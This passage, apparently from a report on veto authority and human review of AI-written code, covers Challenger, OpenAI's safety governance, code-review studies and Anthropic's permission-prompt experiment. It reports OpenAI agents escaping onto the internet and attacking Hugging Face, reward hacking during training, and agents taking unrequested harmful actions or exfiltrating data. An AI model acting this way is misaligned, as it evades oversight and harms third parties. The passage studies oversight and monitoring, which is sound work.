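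These powers closely match the failures of 1986. A separate authority over exceptions would have kept Mulloy from granting the waivers himself. The power to define anomalies matters because it determines what gets reported. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme in 1986, told the Rogers Commission that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the reports that should have alerted his office did not exist. A software company has the same problem if the team that wants to release a change can also decide that a failing test is "known" or that a complaint is not an incident.

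Separate funding is meant to preserve the authority to refuse a release. In the early 1960s, NASA set up a reliability and quality office funded by the human space flight programme. By 1963, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office no longer appeared on the organisation charts. Warwick, an aviation journalist, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte on the general principle: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

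One drawback of independence is that people outside a programme tend to know less about it. The Board tried to address this by having the new authority own the hazard-reporting systems and analyse trends, so that it would not depend on the programme for its facts. An independent release approver at a bank would need something similar, such as direct access to test results and incident logs instead of a summary from the product team. Another drawback is that the approver would have little reason to care about delay.

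### Authority that nobody uses

People with the power to stop something often do not use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. The steps trapped him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but none did. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

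Perez, a law professor, also examined how often this happens when AI causes harm. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, and Perez resolved their disagreements in cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. In 340 of those 972, or 35%, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority or the technical means to carry it out. Perez's counts imply that people used an available stop in 238 incidents and failed to use one in nearly three-fifths of the incidents where they could have.

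That share is probably too high for AI in general, since a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to produce an incident report. Perez counts legal powers as well as switches, so many of the people who failed to act were not reviewers. The classification also required difficult judgements about whether a stop was unused or missing. Still, the figures make it unsafe to assume that someone with halting authority will use it.

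Naming the person who can refuse a release helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight has to be deliberate, with an organisation assigning the role to particular people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. Everybody on the escalator had the power to stop it, but nobody had been given that job. Reinartz similarly invited anyone on the call to object and took silence as agreement. If a release instead needs approval from one named person, that person's silence stops it.

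Writing down the grounds for refusal in advance also helps. If the rules require every change to payment authorisation to be tested on out-of-date balances before release, the bank's reviewer can refuse an untested change without accusing a colleague of carelessness. But people can also use a written list as a reason to ignore everything not on it. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joints, and that Thiokol was trying to invent one on the eve of a launch. The person who refuses therefore also needs the power to act on dangers the rules don't cover.

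### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The companies that build coding agents face the same questions about their own models. OpenAI has published the most detail about who decides, in two layers. The first layer is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could contribute to the death or serious injury of thousands of people or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

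The second layer dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for accepting the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, the power to halt releases.

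| Who | How members are chosen | Power over a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms | Recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, which can also decide without the group |
| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Makes the final decision to release or not | The board |
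| Safety and Security Committee | It is a committee of the nonprofit's board | Can require safeguards or halt a release | The California agreement names nobody |

The Safety Advisory Group has expertise but no authority to halt a release. The framework specifically denies it the ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a release by withholding its advice. Its members also depend on the people they advise, because a leader who disliked a member's recommendations could wait for the member's one-year term to end instead of dismissing them. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework under a separate policy, and OpenAI has committed to investigating such reports. OpenAI also keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The framework calls for OpenAI to publish its reasons for major releases, but it does not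 specifically require the company to disclose that its leaders rejected the group's advice.

Once OpenAI decides that a model has reached the framework's "High" level of capability, those who want to release it must show that their safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But if the model's scores on automated tests stay below a set mark, the group may conclude that it has not reached that level, and no special safeguards are required. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off test as a lower limit on what a model can do, which should make this conclusion harder to reach.

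The Safety and Security Committee has much more of what the Columbia board wanted. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, so the company could not answer, as Mulloy did, that nobody had broken a rule. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

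The weaker point is the overlap allowed between the two boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but most of the nonprofit's directors could be. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board. The other directors may have to judge a release as members of the nonprofit's board after supporting it as directors of the company. As a modest safeguard, California requires annual training for them on their duties to each board.

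The California agreement gives no example of a release that the committee has stopped. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That is a fair reason for doubt but weak proof, since a committee with real power might rarely need to use it if staff fixed problems before asking for approval. The committee might also have refused releases in private. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many releases the committee has delayed or changed, even without naming the models.

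### Pauses at the developers, and use inside the company

The published commitments of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft differ in form. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version) commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of its three scenarios about competitors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), which covers its AI products in general, requires that the people responsible for oversight can understand when and how to interrupt a system. Perez compares these documents and describes what each company has undertaken to do, but not who inside it makes the decision. Unless a particular person is responsible for deciding that a delay is needed, a promise to delay "as needed" is of limited use.

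Companies sometimes stop their own work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview in February, after finding *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In April it had also frozen some of its training environments. It had not announced either delay at the time. The lack of public refusals at other companies is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, and outsiders have little means of checking. Both of Anthropic's delays were pauses in development, whereas the prominent interruptions to releases in mid-2026, a delay at OpenAI and a withdrawal at Anthropic, followed requests or orders from the US government.

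Requiring approval only for public release leaves out a growing part of the risk, because developers use their most capable models internally first. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet. Some 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

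OpenAI's framework applies to some internal use, but its requirements vary by capability area. It covers an agent that only employees use if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model at the High level in AI self-improvement, meaning one as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career research engineer, needs only security controls. For biology and chemistry, the safeguards against misuse apply before external release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of the three areas, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

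OpenAI came close to triggering that last rule in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. As Perez recounts, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments. Development continued. By acting on a danger it could not rule out, OpenAI did the opposite of what NASA had asked of Thiokol. But the framework ties a halt in development to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. That uncertainty left the company free to choose a milder response.

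### Whether the frameworks cover a model that is already running

Perez finds that none of the four companies' frameworks provides for stopping a running model, which requires different preparations from refusing a release. The text of OpenAI's framework largely supports this. If the company finds evidence that its safeguards are not working, it commits to checking the information and reviewing the safeguards, and it has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop suddenly. Neither provision requires anyone to switch a model off. However, the board may "reverse a decision", and the framework does not limit this to decisions that the company has not yet carried out, so the board could presumably order the withdrawal of a released model. The framework lacks a trigger, a deadline and a person on duty with the authority to act before the board meets.

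Microsoft's standard also comes closer than the general finding suggests. It asks teams to describe how they would roll a system back and turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach all users. If evidence shows that a system in use is not fit for its purpose, the team must stop promoting that use, fix the problem or discontinue the system. Perez counts discontinuing the system as an option, not a duty, because a team can comply without doing it.

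Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also undertake to withdraw or recall a model if necessary when they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. OpenAI has published a separate document on how its practices align with that code. As with the companies' own frameworks, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### The case for legally protected vetoes

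Everything described so far, apart from the conditions on OpenAI's nonprofit, depends on rules that a company can rewrite. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that the power to refuse should have legal and procedural protection. For military uses of AI research, they propose vetoes over transferring or deploying a technology, but not over inquiry or publication. A committee would use the veto only when a case met thresholds set in advance, such as a credible risk of breaching international law. People who objected to a veto could appeal, and those who imposed it would be protected from retaliation. People whom the technology is likely to harm would sit on the committee with the same power as the experts. At the bank, this would mean giving customers' representatives a vote on the rules for transfers.

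The first of Sahoo and colleagues' two main arguments is that responsibility shrinks as more people share it. In their model, a chain of *n* people, each coordinating with the next with probability *α*, can enforce a share *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n* of the responsibility for an outcome. With their default values of six people and *α* = 0.95, that share is about 13%.

The second argument is about competition. An organisation that holds back loses business to those that do not. The model represents its payoff as

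*U* = *β*(1 − *r*)*r̄* + *γr* − *κr*²

where *r* is the organisation's own restraint on a scale from 0 to 1 and *r̄* is the average restraint of its competitors. The advantage of holding back less than others is *β*, the reputational benefit of restraint is *γ*, and its cost is *κ*. If every organisation makes its best choice given what the others do, they all settle at *r* = *γ*/(2*κ* + *β*), which is 0.15 with the default values. A complete ethics review then prevents only about 2% of the harm, because the model multiplies 13% by 0.15.

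In the same model, a veto prevents all the harm if the enforced level of restraint is 1. This result follows from the assumptions, because Sahoo and colleagues set the enforceable share to 1 whenever a veto exists and choose the level of restraint instead of deriving it. The model is not based on data and leaves out mistaken refusals. It helps show how voluntary restraint can unravel, but it offers no evidence about how well a veto would work.

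Sahoo and colleagues cite historical precedents of mixed value. The research ethics board is a close parallel to a release approver because it can prevent a medical study from starting. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weaker parallel because its main power is to inspect, and an inspector who finds a violation still needs somebody else to act. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests could capture a veto body, and they call for research on real veto decisions.

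### Delay, excess caution and diffused responsibility

The most immediate objection to a refusal is the delay it causes. NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch five times, and Mulloy said afterward that a 53°F limit might have prevented launches until April. But Thiokol's first suggestion, on the afternoon before the launch, was to wait until noon or later the next day. Mulloy treated a refusal that would have delayed one launch by hours or days as if it were a permanent rule. Organisations can avoid this confusion by letting a refusal stop one release without binding the next, and by deciding separately, with more time and data, whether the rule should change.

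Competition makes a release harder to delay, because the public may face the risk anyway if another developer releases a similar model. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Sahoo and colleagues respond to the same pressure by arguing instead that the veto should bind every competitor. Competition is a weaker reason not to delay most software. For example, a bank that postpones a faulty transfer rule protects its own customers whatever other banks do.

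Excess caution is a more serious worry with independent bodies than with individual reviewers. The Challenger managers and the escalator riders failed to stop something because they were under pressure to carry on or had no particular duty to act. An authority with no responsibility for schedule or budget has neither problem, but it might refuse too often because others bear the consequences of delay. An appeal to someone accountable for both safety and results can correct this. For instance, the chief executive could override a refusal, but would have to sign a statement containing the original objection and send it to the board. If the organisation later compares these statements with what happened, it can learn whether its approvers are too cautious or its executives too bold.

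Giving too many people a veto can also diffuse responsibility. Suppose five people must each approve every change at the bank. Each works as well as the good reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 60% of harmful changes and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99% of the harmful changes and block about 23% of the harmless ones. But if each relaxes because four others will look, and catches only 13.6% of the harmful changes, together they catch about 52%, fewer than one good reviewer alone. They may still block as many harmless changes as before. The Challenger reviews had a similar weakness. Upper-level managers certified the shuttle for flight after the levels below them had reported no problem with the seals.

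## What human reviewers catch, and how volume changes it

A reviewer with full authority still has to know when to refuse. That requires understanding why someone asked for a change and how it will affect other systems, but the changed lines show only what the code does. At the bank, the reviewer would find the purpose of the change in the product manager's request, and would need to know about another system to spot the problem with stored balances.

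When a colleague writes the code, the reviewer can ask about these things, but a coding agent's change may arrive with nobody able to answer. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code after merging. They did not reject requests simply because AI had written them. Rahman and colleagues call a lack of rationale, validation and ownership *reviewability debt*, because the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor left out, even if the change is correct.

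The size of a change also makes it harder to review. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report that agents change many files in a single session and produce more code than peer reviewers can absorb. Agents also leave out things the developer asked for or add things nobody requested. The developer's intention is often recorded only in the conversation with the agent, so a reviewer who sees only the finished change has trouble telling a deliberate choice from a mistake.

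The style of the code gives little warning of errors. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that people typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output. In 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers committed. The person who requested the code may not know it well either. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers answered questions about a script that an agent had written for them. None could say how many functions it had, and only half understood what the first one did.

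### How many planted faults people find

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant faults and count how many they find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent delivered code with a *silent defect*, an error that the supplied checks did not expose. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

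One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. The bank's reviewer needed the same kind of test, with a customer who had just emptied an account.

Participants seldom failed through inaction. In 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. They examined a risk that mattered to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35 of those. They recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 and did not see what the evidence meant in the other five. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised, and repaired two others without a targeted test.

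Participants were usually confident even when they had failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

The share of silent defects resolved also rose with programming skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The advanced group had only seven members, but their rate is close to the 60% assumed for the good reviewer in the veto formula. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier solutions.

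Some of the agent's other mistakes caused the supplied checks to fail visibly, which seems to have made people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success can restore trust.

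The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. The tasks were also much smaller than real software, and at least one participant admitted checking less because the stakes felt low. People who review payment code might try harder, though they would also have more code to read.

Another way to reduce the reading is to have people review short statements of what the code should do. One kind is the *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if a condition does not hold, for example if a list of results is not sorted. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten AI-written assertions each and asked whether each one correctly described a function. The programmers were right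 about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 for both.

The errors can be small. In one example from Kaufman and colleagues, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance, but the AI's assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, which are the closest of all. Someone who compares the assertion with the description phrase by phrase can easily miss this. The programmers' answers carried some information, since they rejected about half of the bad assertions and a quarter of the good ones, but a reviewer with that record would hold up a lot of harmless work. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the faults of newer models may be rarer or harder to see.

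Reviewers were already missing serious faults before AI wrote much code and increased the demands on them. In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment with about 150 developers, 37% of participants found one planted security vulnerability and 53% found another. Most of those who missed the harder one said they had focused on something other than security or had overlooked the code, while a few lacked the necessary knowledge.

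### Whether a label changes how people review

A warning label might help reviewers who trust AI-written code too much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked longer at labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues use as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found.

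*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Microsoft in which 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note that the code's author had used AI affected neither the engineers' ratings of the code nor the number of comments they made. Some engineers made no comments, even on code with bugs, and partway through the study Butler and colleagues began to require at least one.

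Engineers did rate the same code as better, more readable and more secure when its author appeared to be a principal engineer instead of a junior one. The title could mislead reviewers when a senior engineer submits an agent's work, because the engineer's reputation may be a poor guide to code they did not write and may not have read.

### Who does the reviewing

The number of people using agents has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using them in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026. Each code change also seems to take more reviewing. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews in firms that adopted agents, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on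 AI-written code than on human-written code.

Reviewers can ask an AI system to explain code to them, but this may not reduce their work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance raised the workload of reading code, regardless of the code's size or the reader's experience. The paper's explanation is that people still have to understand the code and now also have to compare the assistant's account with their own. Accountability adds to the effort. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results "line by line" because they were accountable for them.

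Much of this burden falls on people who did not create it. A contributor can generate a change in minutes and leave the project's maintainer to work out whether it is safe. Rahman and colleagues describe how open-source projects have responded. One analysis they cite found policies on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. Another, covering 294 repositories, found that one-time contributors had their changes merged 18% less often than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The shortage of reviewers may therefore be hurting newcomers too.

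In other projects, nobody independent looks at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. About 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of those, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. More than a quarter of the human comments gave the agent instructions instead of assessing its work. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so these figures probably understate how often people looked at it.

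The trend over time is less clear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written pull requests were self-reviewed. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The paper also notes a study with the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

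For high-stakes software, it makes sense to count that developer as the author. The bank engineer who asked for fewer failed transfers already believes the retry logic is a good idea, and so is unlikely to notice that the idea itself is the fault.

Code review also misses what the agent does while writing the code. An agent may delete files, read passwords or run a command on a live system, and the finished change may show no trace of it. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about how they check generated code and agent actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users encounter more incidents and more approval prompts, but the result gives little support to the idea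 that awareness alone makes people careful.

### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

A coding agent that asks for approval before every risky command can make dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large experiment on it.

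Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed.

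Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The veto formula uses this rate for the weak reviewer. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether an agent's command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses, well below their rate for all commands. In this experiment, having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little.

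Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw a single planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 or more prompts may have clicked faster from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

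Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved an obviously dangerous command, so fatigue during the session can't explain much of this failure. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or may have felt that nothing was at stake. Dissanayake and colleagues observed a different failure, in which most participants looked for faults and still missed them. An organisation that treats both failures as a lack of care will probably choose the wrong remedy for one of them.

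Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use of Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts disabled.

A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it is not good evidence of growing trust. The planted command matters because it shows what people do when they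 should refuse.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people who approve nearly every command will still refuse other requests. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they prefer a better approach, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It looked for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. These occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so differences between users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

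There are other reasons to treat the results with caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to announce that the classifier would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if they approved a dangerous command. A bank engineer with access to live accounts might read more carefully. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study supplies the detection rate in the veto formula but not the rate of mistaken refusals.

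The 89% figure is for clearly dangerous commands. In the earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which leaves open whether a classifier should replace a person in the most important cases.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

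If each request uses up some attention, sending more of them to a person could make the result less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a simple rule for a reviewer's reliability, *r*, meaning the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

The load is the number of requests so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to capacity, the reviewer catches everything. Each request beyond it lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, which is 20 requests over capacity, and 20% from the 65th onward.

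Turan applies the rule to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, and classifies 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or be blocked. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without approval and the rest go to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

If the guard sends everything, the reviewer faces 125 requests and handles the last 61 at a reliability of 0.2. The reviewer would miss about 52% of the dangerous actions if they were evenly spread. Turan's simulation gives 57%, probably because the dangerous actions in this set come slightly later than average.

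At the best setting, the guard sends 64% of the 125 actions, or 80, to the reviewer, and only 16 of those are now reviewed at the lowest reliability. The other 45 skip review. Only 42 of the 125 actions are safe, so at least three dangerous ones run without review. Even so, fewer dangerous actions get through overall because the reviewer is fresher. The share falls to 42%, or about 35 of the 83 instead of 47.

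| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan did not measure human reviewers but assumed that their reliability falls, and the conclusion that more review can be worse follows from that assumption. The percentages are high partly because Turan picked difficult cases, two-thirds of them dangerous, whereas most commands a real agent proposes are harmless. One person assigned the labels, and when three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. The model also does not include breaks, so a bank that gave its reviewers a rest or shared the queue among several people could send them more to review.

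The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate fell from about 17% to 5%. If those numbers are closer to the truth, cutting the number of prompts could recover only about 12 percentage points, unless a long period with fewer prompts also weakened the habit of approving them. Reducing the load is worth doing, but reviewers would still need better information.

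### What raises detection

Telling people what to look for can make a large difference. In *Less is More*, developers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability as those who weren't. The figure is probably an odds ratio, since more than half of all participants found at least one flaw. But such an instruction, like written grounds for refusal, doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to list.

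Evidence supplied with the request also helps reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial tools show only the raw command on a single line.

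In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much additional information helps. In one example, an agent is allowed to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who has not followed the earlier steps.

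Hossain and colleagues divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
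| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another eight percentage points, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest, and participants rated the work as more demanding (43 out of 100, compared with 27). A company that adopts such prompts therefore has to send fewer of them or hire more reviewers.

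An AI system's commentary helps reviewers less reliably than facts they can check. Kaufman and colleagues found that explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit, and that poor ones could make people less accurate and more confident. In the experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automated review found no more of the planted problems than those who worked alone, and hardly any that the automated review had missed. One remedy the paper proposes is to show the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted comments. Today's AI reviewers are much better than those of 2024, but a more accurate list might make people even less inclined to look beyond it.

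Smaller changes should help because there is less to understand. The evidence is less direct, since none of these experiments gave people the same fault in a large change and a small one. Kaufman and colleagues limited their experiment to ten items because participants in a pilot lost attention after that. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that even AI reviewers, which don't tire, were worse at catching bugs in larger and more varied changes, although the best of them caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging.

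Splitting work into small pieces has two drawbacks. It produces more requests, which wears reviewers down, and it can hide a fault that arises only when the pieces are combined. Suppose one change makes the bank's service store the last known balance so the app can display it when the balance system is slow. A month later, another change lets the authorisation code read that stored balance. Each change looks reasonable by itself. The reviewer of the later change can see the danger only if the request includes where the balance comes from and how old it may be.

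Reviewing the plan avoids some of this, because a plan is short and comes before the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes planning with the agent as a form of oversight that prevents errors. Reviewing the finished code was so difficult that developers treated passing tests as a guarantee of correctness. If the plan for the bank's change included the sentence "if the balance does not arrive in time, use the last known balance", a payments specialist who can't read code could object to it. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, though nobody in these studies planted a dangerous step in one to see how many reviewers would notice.

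The agent may also build something other than what the reviewer approved. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. Maddila and colleagues describe a tool that Meta built to detect this. One AI model infers the developer's intention from the conversation and related documents, another describes in plain language what the code does, and the tool scores the difference. It also picks out the parts of a large change that most need human review. In a trial at Meta, the scores reduced the mismatch between intention and code by a further 5.76 points (p = 0.026). Maddila and colleagues also report that nobody has traced a defect to the changes that authors reviewed themselves with the tool. This is weaker evidence than a planted fault would provide, because it leaves out defects that nobody has noticed.

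## Which AI-written changes need a person's approval

If an organisation's staff cannot carefully review every change, it has to choose which ones a person must approve, and few organisations have a settled rule for this. In the survey that Kerner reported, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

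A company could decide which changes need a person's approval based on who wrote them or the harm they could do. It could instead have people approve the rules that agents work under, or replace human code review with tests, AI reviewers and mathematical proofs.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

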